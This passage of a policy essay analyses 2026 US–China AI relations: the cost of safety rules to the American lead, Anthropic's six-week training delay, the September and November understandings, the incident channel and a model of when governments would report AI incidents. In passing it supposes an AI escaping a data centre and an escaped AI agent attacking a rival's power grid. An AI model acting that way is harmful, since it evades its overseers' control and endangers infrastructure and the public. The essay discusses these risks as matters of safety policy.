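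If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% cost would reduce that advantage to 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the 2% cost would shorten the lead by three to six days. He also cites an IFP projection that sales of a chip more advanced than the H200 could have cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

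The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 50 for safety rules to shorten the American lead as much as those chip sales. Its main weakness is that it covers only light rules. A requirement to delay training or hold back a dangerous model could shorten the lead by months. Alexander acknowledges that much stricter rules could one day slow the United States substantially, perhaps when China has solved its chip shortage. He also thinks safety rules might help the American lead, since a data centre that an AI cannot break out of is also harder for Chinese spies to break into.

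### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic recently accepted a delay of this more expensive kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continued during the delay.

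If every American lab had done the same and China had not slowed down at all, the delay would have used up 6–12% of a lead of one to two years. Even a four-month lead would have been longer than the delay. The United States can therefore take pauses of this length without losing its lead.

It is less clear how much a six-week delay would improve safety. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about a twentieth of the delay, which is not surprising when one company stops one kind of work and its competitors carry on. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal or better behaved, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

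Amodei had also publicly supported the Diffusion Rule, so he has been consistent in wanting both a national lead and some use of it for safety. But the lead over China belongs to American companies as a group, and Anthropic competes with the others. If a lab waits six weeks, its American rivals can use that time to take its customers, however far behind China is. Export controls don't reduce that pressure, and could add to it by leaving more chips for Anthropic's American rivals.

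## US–China agreements on AI in 2026

The United States wrote its export rules unilaterally, but in 2026 it also reached two understandings with China on the dangers of AI, one in Washington in September and one in Shenzhen in November. Neither limits compute or the speed of development, or commits either country to spending on safety.

### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, but these produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They held no further official talks on AI for more than two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

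Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political discussions. The first session took place in September, about four months after Bessent's statement, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

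Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese government's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

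The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the AI agreement in almost the same words as the Chinese version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts of the November meeting differ much more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
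| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in November | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans must be involved in major military actions | AI must always stay under human control, with no mention of the military |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's text includes no such agreement. The disagreement is trivial, but it means the two governments gave different accounts of the deal from the first day.

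### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue met its deadline. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October for the date and whether senior officials would attend, spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn). Bessent said in November that the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but he may have meant the September decision, not a meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as due that month.

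Neither government seems to have announced a session by early December, and no results are public. They may have met without announcing it. The word "exchange" could also cover the conversation about AI that Trump and Xi had in Shenzhen.

The incident channel is equally vague. Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a warning must contain, and EconoTimes adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

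### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would require a human to take part when a drone picks a target, but the second would allow the drone to pick targets alone once a general had ordered the operation.

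China's account mentions neither. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI in general and keep it under human control. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it also leaves out military AI.

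The evidence for the agreement is therefore what one American official said on television. The claim is plausible, since Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. It would also be very hard to check, because satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether an officer approved an attack or software launched it.

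### What went on as before

The competition over compute continued throughout. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. That week the United States had a new agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it, Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI (China News Service).

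Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump said on the day of the meeting that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI. Udinmwen also reports that Washington was strengthening its ban on Chinese companies. Texas had already barred DeepSeek's chatbot from state government devices in January 2025, and other states had followed. Such bans take customers from Chinese companies but do not directly reduce their compute.

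Both countries also kept their plans to build more compute. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was developing its own chips.

One part of the September package may affect the technological balance, but it is in the trade agreement. In a 2025 truce, the United States delayed an export rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. In September the two governments extended the results of their 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, which probably include this delay. If so, they were willing to bargain over technology controls, as long as they did so in a trade deal and the concession was temporary.

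### Why these subjects were easier

An incident channel needs some staff and a secure line, and it adds no compute to either side. A share target gives a government reason to object to a rival's gains only in compute. A government with a high target, which would refuse an equal split of new compute, can therefore accept an incident channel without moving any further from its target.

A limit on compute would be much harder to agree on. The United States has roughly nine times as much compute as China, and a freeze would make China accept that ratio for as long as the agreement lasted. Equal ceilings at the current US level would let China's compute grow roughly ninefold while the United States could not add any.

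Whether a compromise in between exists depends on what the United States wants. If it wanted only twice China's compute, it could stop at nine units and let China grow to 4.5. If it wants as large a lead as possible, every unit China adds is a loss, and no compromise exists. Any limit would also need an agreed count of each side's chips, whereas a channel for warnings would not.

The conditions for cooperation in the relative gains models also help explain the result:

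- Each country compares itself mainly with one rival, which is the hardest case for a deal on compute.
- War between them would be extremely costly, so both should in theory be able to tolerate unequal gains. A pledge to keep humans in charge helps to preserve this condition by making it less likely that software starts a war. But it would not stop either side from using AI to find the other's submarines.
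- Compensation was unnecessary, because both countries benefit from avoiding an accident. A limit on compute would probably require it.

Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations could make compensation easier. The two governments are already discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, and they still disagree about rare earths. But advanced chips, perhaps the most obvious thing to offer China, would change the balance. Beijing has also been restricting imports of H200 chips, so it may not value that offer highly.

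### Warnings reveal information

The dialogue can also help each country learn about its rival's AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that it gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn about American models in the same way, because a country that reports an accident reveals what its AI can do and where its controls failed.

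A small example shows when a government would still send a warning. Suppose that a warning costs the sender 1 in lost secrets and is worth 4 to the receiver. It may also bring the sender a benefit d, because the receiver is less likely to mistake the incident for an attack and retaliate. If the sender subtracts r times the receiver's gain from its own, it will send the warning whenever

d > 1 + 4r

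A government that doesn't mind its rival's gains (r = 0) needs a benefit above 1, rising to above 3 at r = 0.5. An escaped AI agent that breaks into the other country's power grid could easily meet this condition. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing emphasises the danger that a rival could misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation.

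An accident inside a laboratory is different, because the other country would not notice it and has no reason to retaliate. With d at zero, the sender loses by giving a warning unless it expects warnings in return. The two countries are then in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each needs a patience of at least

(1 + 4r)/(4 + r)

This is 0.25 at r = 0 and 0.67 at r = 0.5, below the 0.5 and 0.78 in the earlier example of a repeated dilemma. The payoffs are invented, but they suggest that rivals could report even laboratory accidents to each other. The larger problem is that neither country can easily punish the other for cheating, because it can't tell whether a silent partner has had no accidents or has hidden them. The channel will therefore probably work best for incidents that cross a border, and worst for the near misses that safety researchers in both countries could learn the most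 from.

Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors could also favor the United States. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, while the leading American labs mostly keep their best models private, so a rule against releasing powerful models would require a bigger change from China. That may be one reason the published results did not include such a rule.

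### A first step, or cooperation at the edges

Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Events in 2026 give this view some support. The 2024 talks led to nothing, but within six months in 2026 the two countries held a first session, agreed to create an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, reached a common position on military AI. Officials who learn whom to call and find that the other side answers may later be able to discuss harder subjects.

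The less hopeful reading is that the governments cooperated only on issues that did not affect who is ahead. Bessent came close to saying this when he argued that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". On this view, further meetings could produce more statements about human control while both countries build as fast as before.

The agreements so far fit the second reading better. Nothing in them would lead a lab to slow down or a government to buy fewer chips. The channel could even encourage some risk-taking if officials came to believe it made accidents manageable, though it seems too modest to have much effect. But the first year would look almost the same under either reading, since governments hoping to build trust would also begin with the easy subjects.

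The nuclear precedent is mixed. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 did not restrain the Soviet buildup, which went from about 90 ICBM launchers to about 1,600 in the nine years before the first limits on missile launchers. There is also less time to agree on limits for AI. If sales of AI computing power kept doubling every nine months, they would grow about 4,000-fold in nine years.

The 1972 arms limits became possible when each side had a force that could survive an attack and satellites that could count the other's launchers. The absence of these conditions in 1963 probably mattered more than a lack of trust. Exchanging views would not provide anything similar for compute, but a dialogue could if technical staff worked on ways to count chips, or to verify what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. China's preference for technical talks would suit such work, although American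 officials might suspect that China wanted to learn about US hardware.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen, they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could assign staff to the incident channel and list reportable events. Including compute verification would be more telling, because neither country needs it for their existing agreements.
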